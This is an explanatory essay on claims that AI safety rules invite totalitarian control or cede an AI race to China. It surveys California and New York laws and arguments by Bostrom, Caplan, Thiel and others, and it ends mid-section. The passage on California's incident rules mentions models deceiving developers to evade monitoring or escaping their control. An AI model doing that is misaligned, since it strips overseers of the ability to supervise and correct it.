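# Objections that AI safety rules are totalitarian or would lose a race with China

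## What AI safety rules ask for and the two objections to them

AI safety rules are legal duties meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as mass deaths from a weapon built with its help, or a system that escapes its developer's control. They do not include rules on bias, copyright or privacy. In September 2026 some of the people whom safety rules would bind asked for restraint. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported it. President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings in a speech the next day, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" (Basu, *Washington's AI paralysis*, 2026). On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" to control the technology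 (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

People raise two objections to almost every proposed AI safety rule. The first is that the rules lead towards totalitarian control, because a government that wants to stop dangerous AI must watch who has powerful computers and what they do with them. It would then keep those powers and find other uses for them. The second is that the rules would give China the lead in AI, because American developers would slow down to comply while Chinese developers carried on. An authoritarian state would end up with the stronger technology.

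Several terms recur in this dispute. Compute is computing power, mostly from specialised chips, and developers need a great deal of it to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most generally capable models at a given time. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run it and that it cannot be recalled by a later rule. Export controls are American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. It comes up often because the main American safety rules are state laws, and in December 2025 Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the order as aimed at "burdensome" state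 laws.

### The rules in order of severity

The mildest AI safety rules require only disclosure. A developer must publish its safety plan or report its tests and accidents, but officials get no power to block a model. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the standard example. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

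The next kind of rule requires developers to test for dangers and report both their findings and any incidents to the government. In September 2026, Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were pursuing such a plan, which Basu describes as a duty on companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Illinois has gone further on outside checks. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work, but does not certify that a model is safe, so a developer with a weak safety plan could pass by following it. The bill had support from both parties, although the Trump administration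 strongly opposed state laws on AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists Republican and Democratic sponsors and records votes of 110–0 in the state's House and 52–5 in its Senate.

Under a licensing system, a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model, so it cannot go ahead if the regulator does nothing. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed such a system in September 2023, in an outline for a federal AI law. An independent oversight body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that they test the models before release and maintain a risk management programme.

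The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to carry some means of verifying their location, so that officials can catch smuggling to China. The place of chip tracking in this order is debatable. A location check may burden a chip's owner much less than a licence burdens a developer, but it continues after the chip is sold. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also describes tags that show where a chip is and how it is used as a key technology for monitoring any future international pause.

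Coordinated pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Amodei, for example, asked companies rather than a legislature to do this. He also asked that independent evaluators get complete access to the leading laboratories.

The most demanding proposal is a pause, which would halt the training of more capable models. One country could pause alone, or many could agree to pause together. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the United States to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and pause advanced development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. The campaign group Pause AI asks mainly for an international halt under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Governments have asked for less. Roytburg reports that before the UN meeting in September 2026, the leaders of over 20 countries, most of them in Europe,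 called for binding rules on the safety of advanced AI, and that neither the United States nor China supported the call.

### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill. The enacted text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because the threshold measures compute rather than ability, a very capable model that took fewer operations to train falls outside the law. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, since it told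 the state's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the definitions.

The statute targets "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not include job losses, political bias or offensive output.

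A large developer's central duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The statute requires the framework to explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about that, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. California does not dictate the answers or have to approve the framework, but a developer that doesn't follow its own framework is breaking the law.

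A large developer must also publish a report before or at the release of each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include injuries or deaths from a stolen or uncontrolled model. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish. They must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers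 or violations.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the text, including the definition of catastrophic risk, now matches California's word for word, and the remaining differences are mostly in deadlines, penalties and administration. Some descriptions of the act still reflect the old version. Levi and colleagues, writing in July 2026, gave New York a threshold of 100 victims and a test of $100 million in compute costs, but the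 final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it occurred |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
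| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A filing every two years and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act itself |

The registration clause bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current filing. The filing consists of names, addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing system, the act has no step at which an official approves or refuses a model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

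New York has also set up a regulator with the power to write rules, housed in its Department of Financial Services. It was still tiny in September 2026, when Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported its first full-time hire. In November the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

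In September 2026 Newsom signed two more California laws. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 orders a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. This objection to fragmented rules is common in business regulation and doesn't depend on claims about tyranny or China.

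### Which rule an objection is about

SB 53 requires a small number of very large companies to provide documents. It gives California no power to hold back a model or monitor what people do with their own computers, so the charge of totalitarian control has very little basis. A worldwide halt, however, would require someone to make sure that no company or government in any country was secretly training a large model for as long as the halt lasted. It is reasonable to ask what powers that would take and who would hold them.

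The China objection, by contrast, is strongest against an American pause without a Chinese one, since that would stop one side and leave the other free to continue. A treaty that China signed and obeyed would remove much of the objection's force, but the inspections needed to check compliance would make the worry about control worse. Chip tracking may put off someone who fears surveillance, but it makes smuggling harder, which gives someone who fears China a reason to want it. So nobody can test the claims that "AI safety rules would lose the race" or "AI safety rules lead to tyranny" until the people making them say which rule they mean. Trump's "globalist scheme" remark was about international oversight, and even if it is entirely right, it has no bearing on whether Anthropic should have to publish a safety plan in California.

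Opponents of the mild rules can fairly reply that mild rules expand. Astral Codex Ten, which defends the rules, concedes that activists start with small requests and move up to larger ones. Its author had heard that the next two would be outside audits and location checks on chips. Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would set minimum standards for the frameworks that developers now write as they please. Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". That would probably need a new law, because the RAISE Act's rulemaking clause mentions only further reporting and publication duties.

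The objectors are therefore right that the rules have been getting stricter since 2025, but the change so far is small. The California, New York and Illinois acts all let the developer decide whether to train or release a model. Licensing, let alone a treaty, would require new votes in legislatures that have so far declined to go that far. Someone who opposes SB 53 because of where it might lead has to argue both that legislatures will pass those stricter rules and that the rules would do harm.

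## The case that safety rules lead to totalitarian control

Totalitarian rule is more than harsh government. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, borrows a list of its features from the historian Richard Pipes in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The features are an official ideology that covers all of life, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the media and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. None of the state safety laws described above looks anything like this, and the main writers on the subject do not pretend otherwise. Their claim is that safety rules start a process that could end there. Assembled from its main versions, the argument has five steps:

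1. People who fear extinction will accept almost any price for safety.
2. Software crosses borders, so a rule in one country leaves the danger in place, and only worldwide control would work.
3. Enforcing worldwide control means watching computers and the researchers who use them.
4. A world authority has no rival state to show it up and no foreign country to which its subjects can flee, so its abuses go uncorrected.
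5. Advanced AI then lets the authority detect and defeat opposition indefinitely.

Hardly anyone defends all five. Some of the most detailed arguments for worldwide control and surveillance come from people on the safety side who fear the result.

### Fear as a route to power

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks a tyrant could gain power over the whole world by promising to save it. He compares such a tyrant to the Antichrist, the false saviour who appears before the end of history in Christian belief, and allows that the word might fit a system or an ideology as well as a person. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, he weighed the fear of Armageddon against the danger of a one-world government. He argued that nuclear weapons and AI have apocalyptic potential and that people should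 take it seriously. But he predicted that an Antichrist would gain power "by talking about Armageddon all the time", as quoted in the Christian magazine Seen & Unseen. His example was *One World or None*, a 1946 film which argued that nations must unite to survive the atomic bomb.

Thiel developed the idea in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. In early February 2026, Fortune reported, citing Le Monde and Politico, that he had taken up the same themes at a closed event in Paris. He repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026. He has argued that the modern Antichrist will look like a protector who promises an end to technological risk, rather than a mad scientist. He also wrote two essays with Sam Wolfe for the religious magazine First Things, "Voyages to the End of the World" and "The Pope and the Antichrist" (Farrow, *Corrupting the Katechon*). The model for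 this Antichrist is a character in a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, a gifted humanitarian who wins the world's affection before he rules it. According to extracts from the second essay in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), Joseph Ratzinger, the future Pope Benedict XVI, opened a 1988 lecture in New York with the same character.

Thiel also discusses safety advocates in the second essay. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that he regards people such as the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as "legionnaires" who don't know whom they serve. In his view, their sincere efforts to prevent disaster help create treaties, matching regulations and AI moratoriums that a later ruler could take over.

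Without the theology, the argument is that someone who wants authority over everybody needs a danger that threatens everybody, and that sincere campaigners make the danger credible. Caplan had made much the same argument in 2008. He observed that totalitarian movements share the belief that something is terribly wrong with the world and that any means of changing it is justified. For the Communists the wrong was private ownership, and for the Nazis it was the supposed decay of the Aryan race. He inferred that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger, and he warned that extreme pessimism about the environment could become the excuse for green totalitarianism.

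Thiel's 1946 example doesn't help him much. Fear of nuclear war was well founded and lasted for decades, yet no world government followed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that the superpowers managed only limited disarmament even though annihilation was possible at any moment. Unlike Thiel, he worries that international control will come too late. The same history suggests that fear alone does not make states give up power, at least to one another. Fear may be more effective at expanding control inside a country, where a government already has police and courts.

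Thiel also has an argument that doesn't depend on a world government. He believes that technology outside computing has largely stalled, and that a society without growth turns into a fight over fixed shares, which ends in autocracy. He sees AI as the main exception to the stagnation, so he thinks regulating it would block the way to renewed growth. In a hostile essay in the magazine Commonweal, Alexander Stern answers that ordinary regulation would help AI create value for people, and that the technology industry wants to avoid it for commercial reasons. Lichtenberg likewise notes that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who might constrain his investments. This commercial interest is a reason to check Thiel's claims carefully, but it doesn't refute them. Lichtenberg's more damaging complaint is that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular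 rule is well designed.

Thiel's older writing is also hard to reconcile with the lectures. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026) quotes an essay he presented in 2004, in which he called a world state "a logical impossibility" unless aliens invaded. In place of the United Nations, he recommended Echelon, a secret system of coordination between intelligence services. Unless he has since changed his mind, he objects to public international bodies and not to surveillance across borders. Thiel's associate Joe Lonsdale is more even-handed in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. He argues that the United States now holds off a world tyranny but could itself become one if it imposed a uniform order on everyone else.

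### The safety side's case for worldwide control

Bostrom's paper is the most useful one for objectors to quote, because he works out what complete protection from dangerous technology would require. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and a technology can't be uninvented.

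Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when their security is at stake. People's motives in this world also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

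Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other people would rediscover the method. Nobody could remove the materials from circulation, and deterrence would not stop people who do not care whether they die. That leaves preventive policing, which would have to stop almost every attempt. Dangers from states, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, would require global governance strong enough to bind those states. Some dangers would require both, since a single country that declined to police its citizens could be the source of a pandemic that killed billions. He calls a state that refused to do this policing for the sake of privacy a "delinquent member of the international community".

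Bostrom also describes what such policing might look like, and calls the system the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

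In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom does not present surveillance and world government as a programme, and he is explicit about their dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let a majority crush unpopular ways of life. A world government would be a "single point of failure" because, if a bad ideology captured it, the regime might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way. Even a system built in advance and kept switched off would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone might switch it on. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not judge whether the remedies would be worth having overall. He concludes that the hypothesis gives people a reason to favour them, in proportion to how likely it is to be true.

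Bostrom then adds two replies to the fear of tyranny. The first is that designers could build a system that works only when several independent bodies consent and that reveals only what an official needs, though he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. The second is that starting a project carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being started in a panic. But he also remarks that his hypothesis would be satisfied if one dominant superpower imposed safety on everyone else, which could reasonably alarm someone worried about tyranny.

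Bostrom includes AI in a list of technologies that might tempt states to strike first, and his example of a remedy for that case is inspecting states. The neck cameras are meant for a different case, in which one person can cause mass death with common materials. Training a frontier model still takes many specialised chips, so AI does not fit that case now, though it would come closer if people could run a truly dangerous model at home. The first steps he suggests are modest and mostly concern biology, such as background checks in some laboratories. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making mass destruction easier in this way and pointed to the dangers of relying too much on governance.

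### A government without rivals

Caplan bases his argument that a world government would be worse than a bad national one on how past totalitarian regimes ended. Outside armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet and Maoist regimes were most secure when they performed worst, while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. They softened later, under successors who were no longer willing to accept the losses. Caplan thinks those successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

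A totalitarian state therefore faces a dilemma. It can shut out the world to keep its future leaders loyal, as North Korea does, but then it stops learning and falls behind rivals that may one day overthrow it. If it stays open, its future leaders find out how other people live. A world state would escape the dilemma because its leaders would have no other society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without a rival overthrowing it. Ordinary people would also lose the option of moving to another country. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, bases much of its case against world government on this inability to "vote with their feet".

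Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000 at 5%, though he admitted that his figures were guesses. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. The argument depends on the 250-fold difference between these two conditional figures, which is based on very few cases. Caplan says that the Soviet bloc's collapse counts as basically one observation.

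Caplan expected world government to arrive gradually and by consent. A treaty on one problem would lead to treaties on many, with economic pressure on countries that stayed out, and an agency with real power over the environment would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. His model for peaceful unification was the European Union. Britain has since left it, which shows that countries can share rules and still be free to leave. By Caplan's own reasoning, a treaty limiting AI would be less dangerous if countries could leave it and continued to govern themselves in everything else. It would also be a weaker safety measure, because the country most eager to build a dangerous system could leave.

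Bostrom suggested in correspondence with Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement. Caplan replied that any world government would start out democratic, and that the danger was its later decay, with no free country left outside it. He also doubted that a nation could use an AI breakthrough to conquer the world, because modern communications would keep it from holding the secret long enough. If he is right, the claim that losing a race to China would be irreversible is weaker, so the two objections to safety rules do not always support each other.

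Caplan accepted that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. He advised against such action because he judged that people have usually exaggerated dangers and underrated doing nothing. Much of the disagreement about AI safety rules is therefore about how dangerous AI is.

### How AI could make the rule permanent

Caplan argued that a regime with committed leaders did not need the constant surveillance George Orwell imagined, and that after Stalin the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. In his view, the danger to the regime came from hidden sceptics inside the party. He therefore feared inventions that would solve the problem of succession: brain scans that exposed disloyal officials, genetic selection for obedience, or longer lives for dictators.

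Caplan's argument extends easily to AI, though he did not extend it in that chapter. An AI system that read every official's messages could look for a reformer like Gorbachev. Machines could also replace some of the soldiers and clerks who might otherwise refuse an order. People who work on AI safety also worry about this. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers tackling global problems, cites Caplan's chapter and directs readers to research on AI governance.

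This last step in the argument depends on AI being extremely powerful, as does the case for strict safety rules. Someone who expects AI to be only moderately important can't consistently claim that rules on it would lead to a permanent tyranny sustained by AI. Thiel is roughly in this position, since he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in 2025 that AI was about as big as the internet in the late 1990s. He can still consistently fear world government and stagnation, but if such a government were permanent, it would have to be because it had no rivals and not because of the technology.

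### Licences and the companies that hold them

Tyranny could come from companies as well as governments. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, fears a handful of companies and thinks licensing would put them in charge. He was responding to "Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards for advanced models and discussed licensing as a way to enforce them. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

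*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep the model itself from the public and offer a restricted service instead, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But people inside the company still have the full model and can adapt it to any purpose. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, they become more powerful than everyone else, perhaps more than any state. Others will then steal the model, bribe someone for it, or manoeuvre themselves into the organisations that control it. Howard writes that the board granting AI licences would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

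Howard adds that the restriction would fail without surveillance. Volunteers could train a model together over the internet on the same chips that run computer games, so an effective ban would have to cover home computers. He quotes the AI policy researcher Yonadav Shavit, who had studied monitoring devices in chips and wrote that policing personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit meant this as a limit on what regulators should attempt, but Howard argues that they would fail unless they went that far. Whether he is right depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs.

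Howard's position is narrower than the title of his essay suggests. If AI stops improving, he says, licensing would be unnecessary and would let some companies capture their regulator, but society could live with that. His severe warning applies only if AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He also supports disclosure and regulation of high-risk uses, with checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. California's SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law, so his essay gives its opponents little support. His argument is weakest where it sharply separates developing a model, which he calls harmless, from using it. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before any customer sees it, and his preferred rules on applications might never cover that use.

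Licensing may not be what concentrates power. Willison (2026) reproduces on a blog, under Howard's tag, a 2026 statement that appears to be Howard's. It criticizes Anthropic for using its top model for its own frontier research while restricting others. For anyone who wants to slow AI's improvement of itself, it proposes that the leading laboratory not use its best model for such research and that everyone else have access to it. On that account, a power imbalance is already growing without an American licensing law. Licensing could still make it worse by keeping out new competitors, but rejecting licences would not by itself give anyone access to the models.

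Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, goes much further than Howard. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, he lists existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle among the ideas that he thinks have demoralised society, and he names statism and central planning as enemies. He takes his argument about power from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge is spread among millions of people, so central planners will always lack most of it. He also claims that slowing AI causes deaths that better AI would have prevented, and calls them "a form of murder". On that view, developers should get the benefit of the doubt. He says little there about how a particular rule would lead to tyranny, but his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", from June of that year, is more specific. In it he uses an old comparison with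 American alcohol prohibition, which sincere Baptists campaigned for and bootleggers profited from. He casts safety campaigners as the Baptists, and AI companies that want regulation to shut out competitors as the bootleggers. Thiel's "legionnaires" play the same role as the Baptists, but in his account the beneficiary is a future world ruler.

### Freedom to publish code and own computers

Some Americans object to certain safety rules regardless of what they might lead to, because they think a government has no business deciding who may write a program or run a computer. The legal form of this objection goes back to the 1990s, when US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

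Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. A panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court agreed in 1999, two to one. It held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, which let officials forbid speech in advance with almost unlimited discretion and too little court review. The judges stressed that they were not declaring all software expressive. The full court then withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the litigation ended without a final ruling on the question. Another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code has First Amendment protection. A third, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), agreed but allowed more regulation of what code does than of what it expresses.

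These cases would matter most to a law that required a licence to publish a model's weights. Opponents would cite *Bernstein* and call the licence a prior restraint. The government would reply that source code counted as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, whereas nobody can read billions of numerical weights. The cases are much less relevant to a rule on training, since building a system is conduct more than publication. Disclosure rules raise a different constitutional problem, because they compel a company to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report on their moderation policies probably violated the First Amendment. So even a mild transparency law could fail a free-speech challenge, although a required report on measures against mass death may be easier to defend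 than one on contested political speech.

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, limits state and local restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes. The government must show that a restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which includes showing why a milder measure would not be enough. This resembles the strictest test that American courts apply to laws burdening fundamental rights.

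The act does not stop every safety rule. Preventing a mass-casualty attack is surely a compelling interest, so a court would have to decide whether the rule was necessary and narrow. The act itself requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. It cannot bind Congress, and a later Montana legislature could repeal it. Still, it shows that a state can limit government power by law before anyone proposes a ban on home computing. Such a law protects against the feared outcome more directly than opposing every rule on AI does.

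### What a slippery-slope argument has to show

A rule can be tyrannical in itself or can make tyranny more likely, and the two claims need different evidence. Whether a rule is tyrannical in itself depends only on what it lets officials do. The cameras that everyone wears around their necks in Bostrom's example would be oppressive as soon as they were switched on. A duty to publish a safety plan is clearly not tyrannical by this test. Requiring a licence to train a model does restrict freedom, but governments also license medicines and airliners, and that has not made them totalitarian.

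The claim that a mild rule leads to tyranny is a slippery-slope argument. Such arguments can be sound, but they have to identify something that makes the later steps more likely once the early one has happened. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, catalogued mechanisms of this kind in "The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope" (2003). One is that an early measure makes a later one easier to carry out. For example, police could use a gun register to find the weapons if a legislature later decided to confiscate them. Another is that a law changes what people regard as normal. The writer Julian Sanchez, quoted by Bostrom, gives a surveillance example in which homes must have cameras that police may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect that limit for years, but the cameras would still be there if worse officials took over.

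The argument's length weakens it. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of ending in permanent tyranny would be about 17%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. These figures are only illustrations, and a 3% chance would still be terrible. But an objector has to show that the rule raises the danger overall, and by enough to outweigh whatever protection it gives. Even without the rule, governments may build surveillance systems for other reasons, and a disaster could frighten voters into accepting far worse measures. In Bostrom's imagined world of easy bombs, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few cities had been destroyed.

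It also matters where a slippery slope ends. Caplan says that parents and governments who choose children's genetic traits are both on a slope, but that the parents' choices end in a varied population while the government's could end in a docile one. For AI rules, one can ask what each step would newly give an official. SB 53 gives him documents. A location check on chips gives him a partial map of where computing power is, which is the kind of equipment Volokh had in mind. A licence requirement gives him the power to refuse, which he can use against a company that has displeased him for some unrelated reason. An international halt would need some worldwide control and monitoring from the start, so an objector has less left to predict. He would still have to show that the enforcing body could extend its authority beyond AI and that its member states would be unable to leave.

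## The case that safety rules would lose a race with China

Someone can trust the American government completely and still oppose a safety rule because of China. Alvin Wang Graylin, a former technology executive who rejects that objection, puts it fairly in one line in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations: "if we slow down, China won't, and they're going to win the race". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

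1. The rule would slow American developers.
2. The American lead is small enough for that delay to lose it.
3. China is pursuing the same goal, and rules of its own would not hold it back.
4. Coming second would be disastrous, and no agreement could bind both countries.

The conclusion is that the United States should not adopt the rule. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, comes close to asserting all four premises in an essay on the Khosla Ventures website. He writes that regulation "could tilt the race in our adversary's direction". He expects China to force AI on its workers with "Tiananmen-style tactics" while the West hesitates over lost jobs. He calls global treaties on AI "a fool's errand" because nobody could verify compliance as inspectors can with nuclear weapons.

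### Why the argument needs every premise

If any one of the premises is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. A rule that doesn't slow developers down can't make them lose the lead. If a rule does slow them down, but by less than their lead, the United States stays in front. If China's own rules delay its developers by the same amount, the gap doesn't change. The United States could also accept losing the lead if second place is tolerable, or avoid losing it if both countries can agree to slow down together.

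The first three premises can be written as a sum. If L is the United States' lead, D is the delay the rule causes in the United States, and C is any delay China's own rules cause there, the lead after the rule is L − D + C. The United States falls behind only if D − C is greater than L. If the lead is six months and nothing delays China, a rule that delays the United States by two weeks leaves it five and a half months ahead, while a one-year American pause leaves it six months behind.

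That treats the delay as a single event. A rule could instead make every month's work a little less productive, and the loss would build up. If American progress ran 5% slower permanently and China advanced at the old American pace, a six-month lead would last ten years. If it ran 25% slower, the lead would last two years. These figures are illustrative and assume that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so slowing American progress might slow China's too.

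An objector who establishes all four premises still has to show that losing the race would be worse than whatever the rule prevents. Khosla addresses this. He thinks an asteroid strike is probably more likely than AI destroying humanity, and that the risk of China destroying the Western system is much larger. Many people who work on AI would not accept his comparison. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

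### How Trump, Vance, Sacks and Schmidt have put it

Trump's version of the argument is the shortest. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He also suggested that winning would help to deal with AI's risks and conceded that "we can put guardrails", according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). But by the next day he had posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that China would gain most from a slowdown, as *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026) reports. His slogan, "whoever wins AI wins", implies that second place means defeat but doesn't explain why.

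Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He told the radio host Glenn Beck that the administration had its "full pedal to the metal", according to Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. He sounded less certain in May 2025, when Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. His answer assumes that no agreement could bind both sides, though he posed this as a question.

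David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI in 2025, applied the argument to regulation in general. Trump had promised to rescind ten rules for every new one, and that month Sacks wrote that without the same attitude to AI "we will lose the AI race". He was attacking a Biden-era rule on chip exports and warned that other regulations were coming.

Sacks was drawing on Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In April 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, Schmidt opposed the idea, saying it would simply benefit China. In May 2025 he and Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that China was level or ahead in several technologies, and that "those who adopt and diffuse a technology the fastest win". They proposed that Americans share more of their AI openly and use it across the economy.

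But two months earlier, in "Superintelligence Strategy", Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang had warned against a government crash programme to build superintelligence first, because they thought rivals might sabotage it.

### The 2025 Senate hearing

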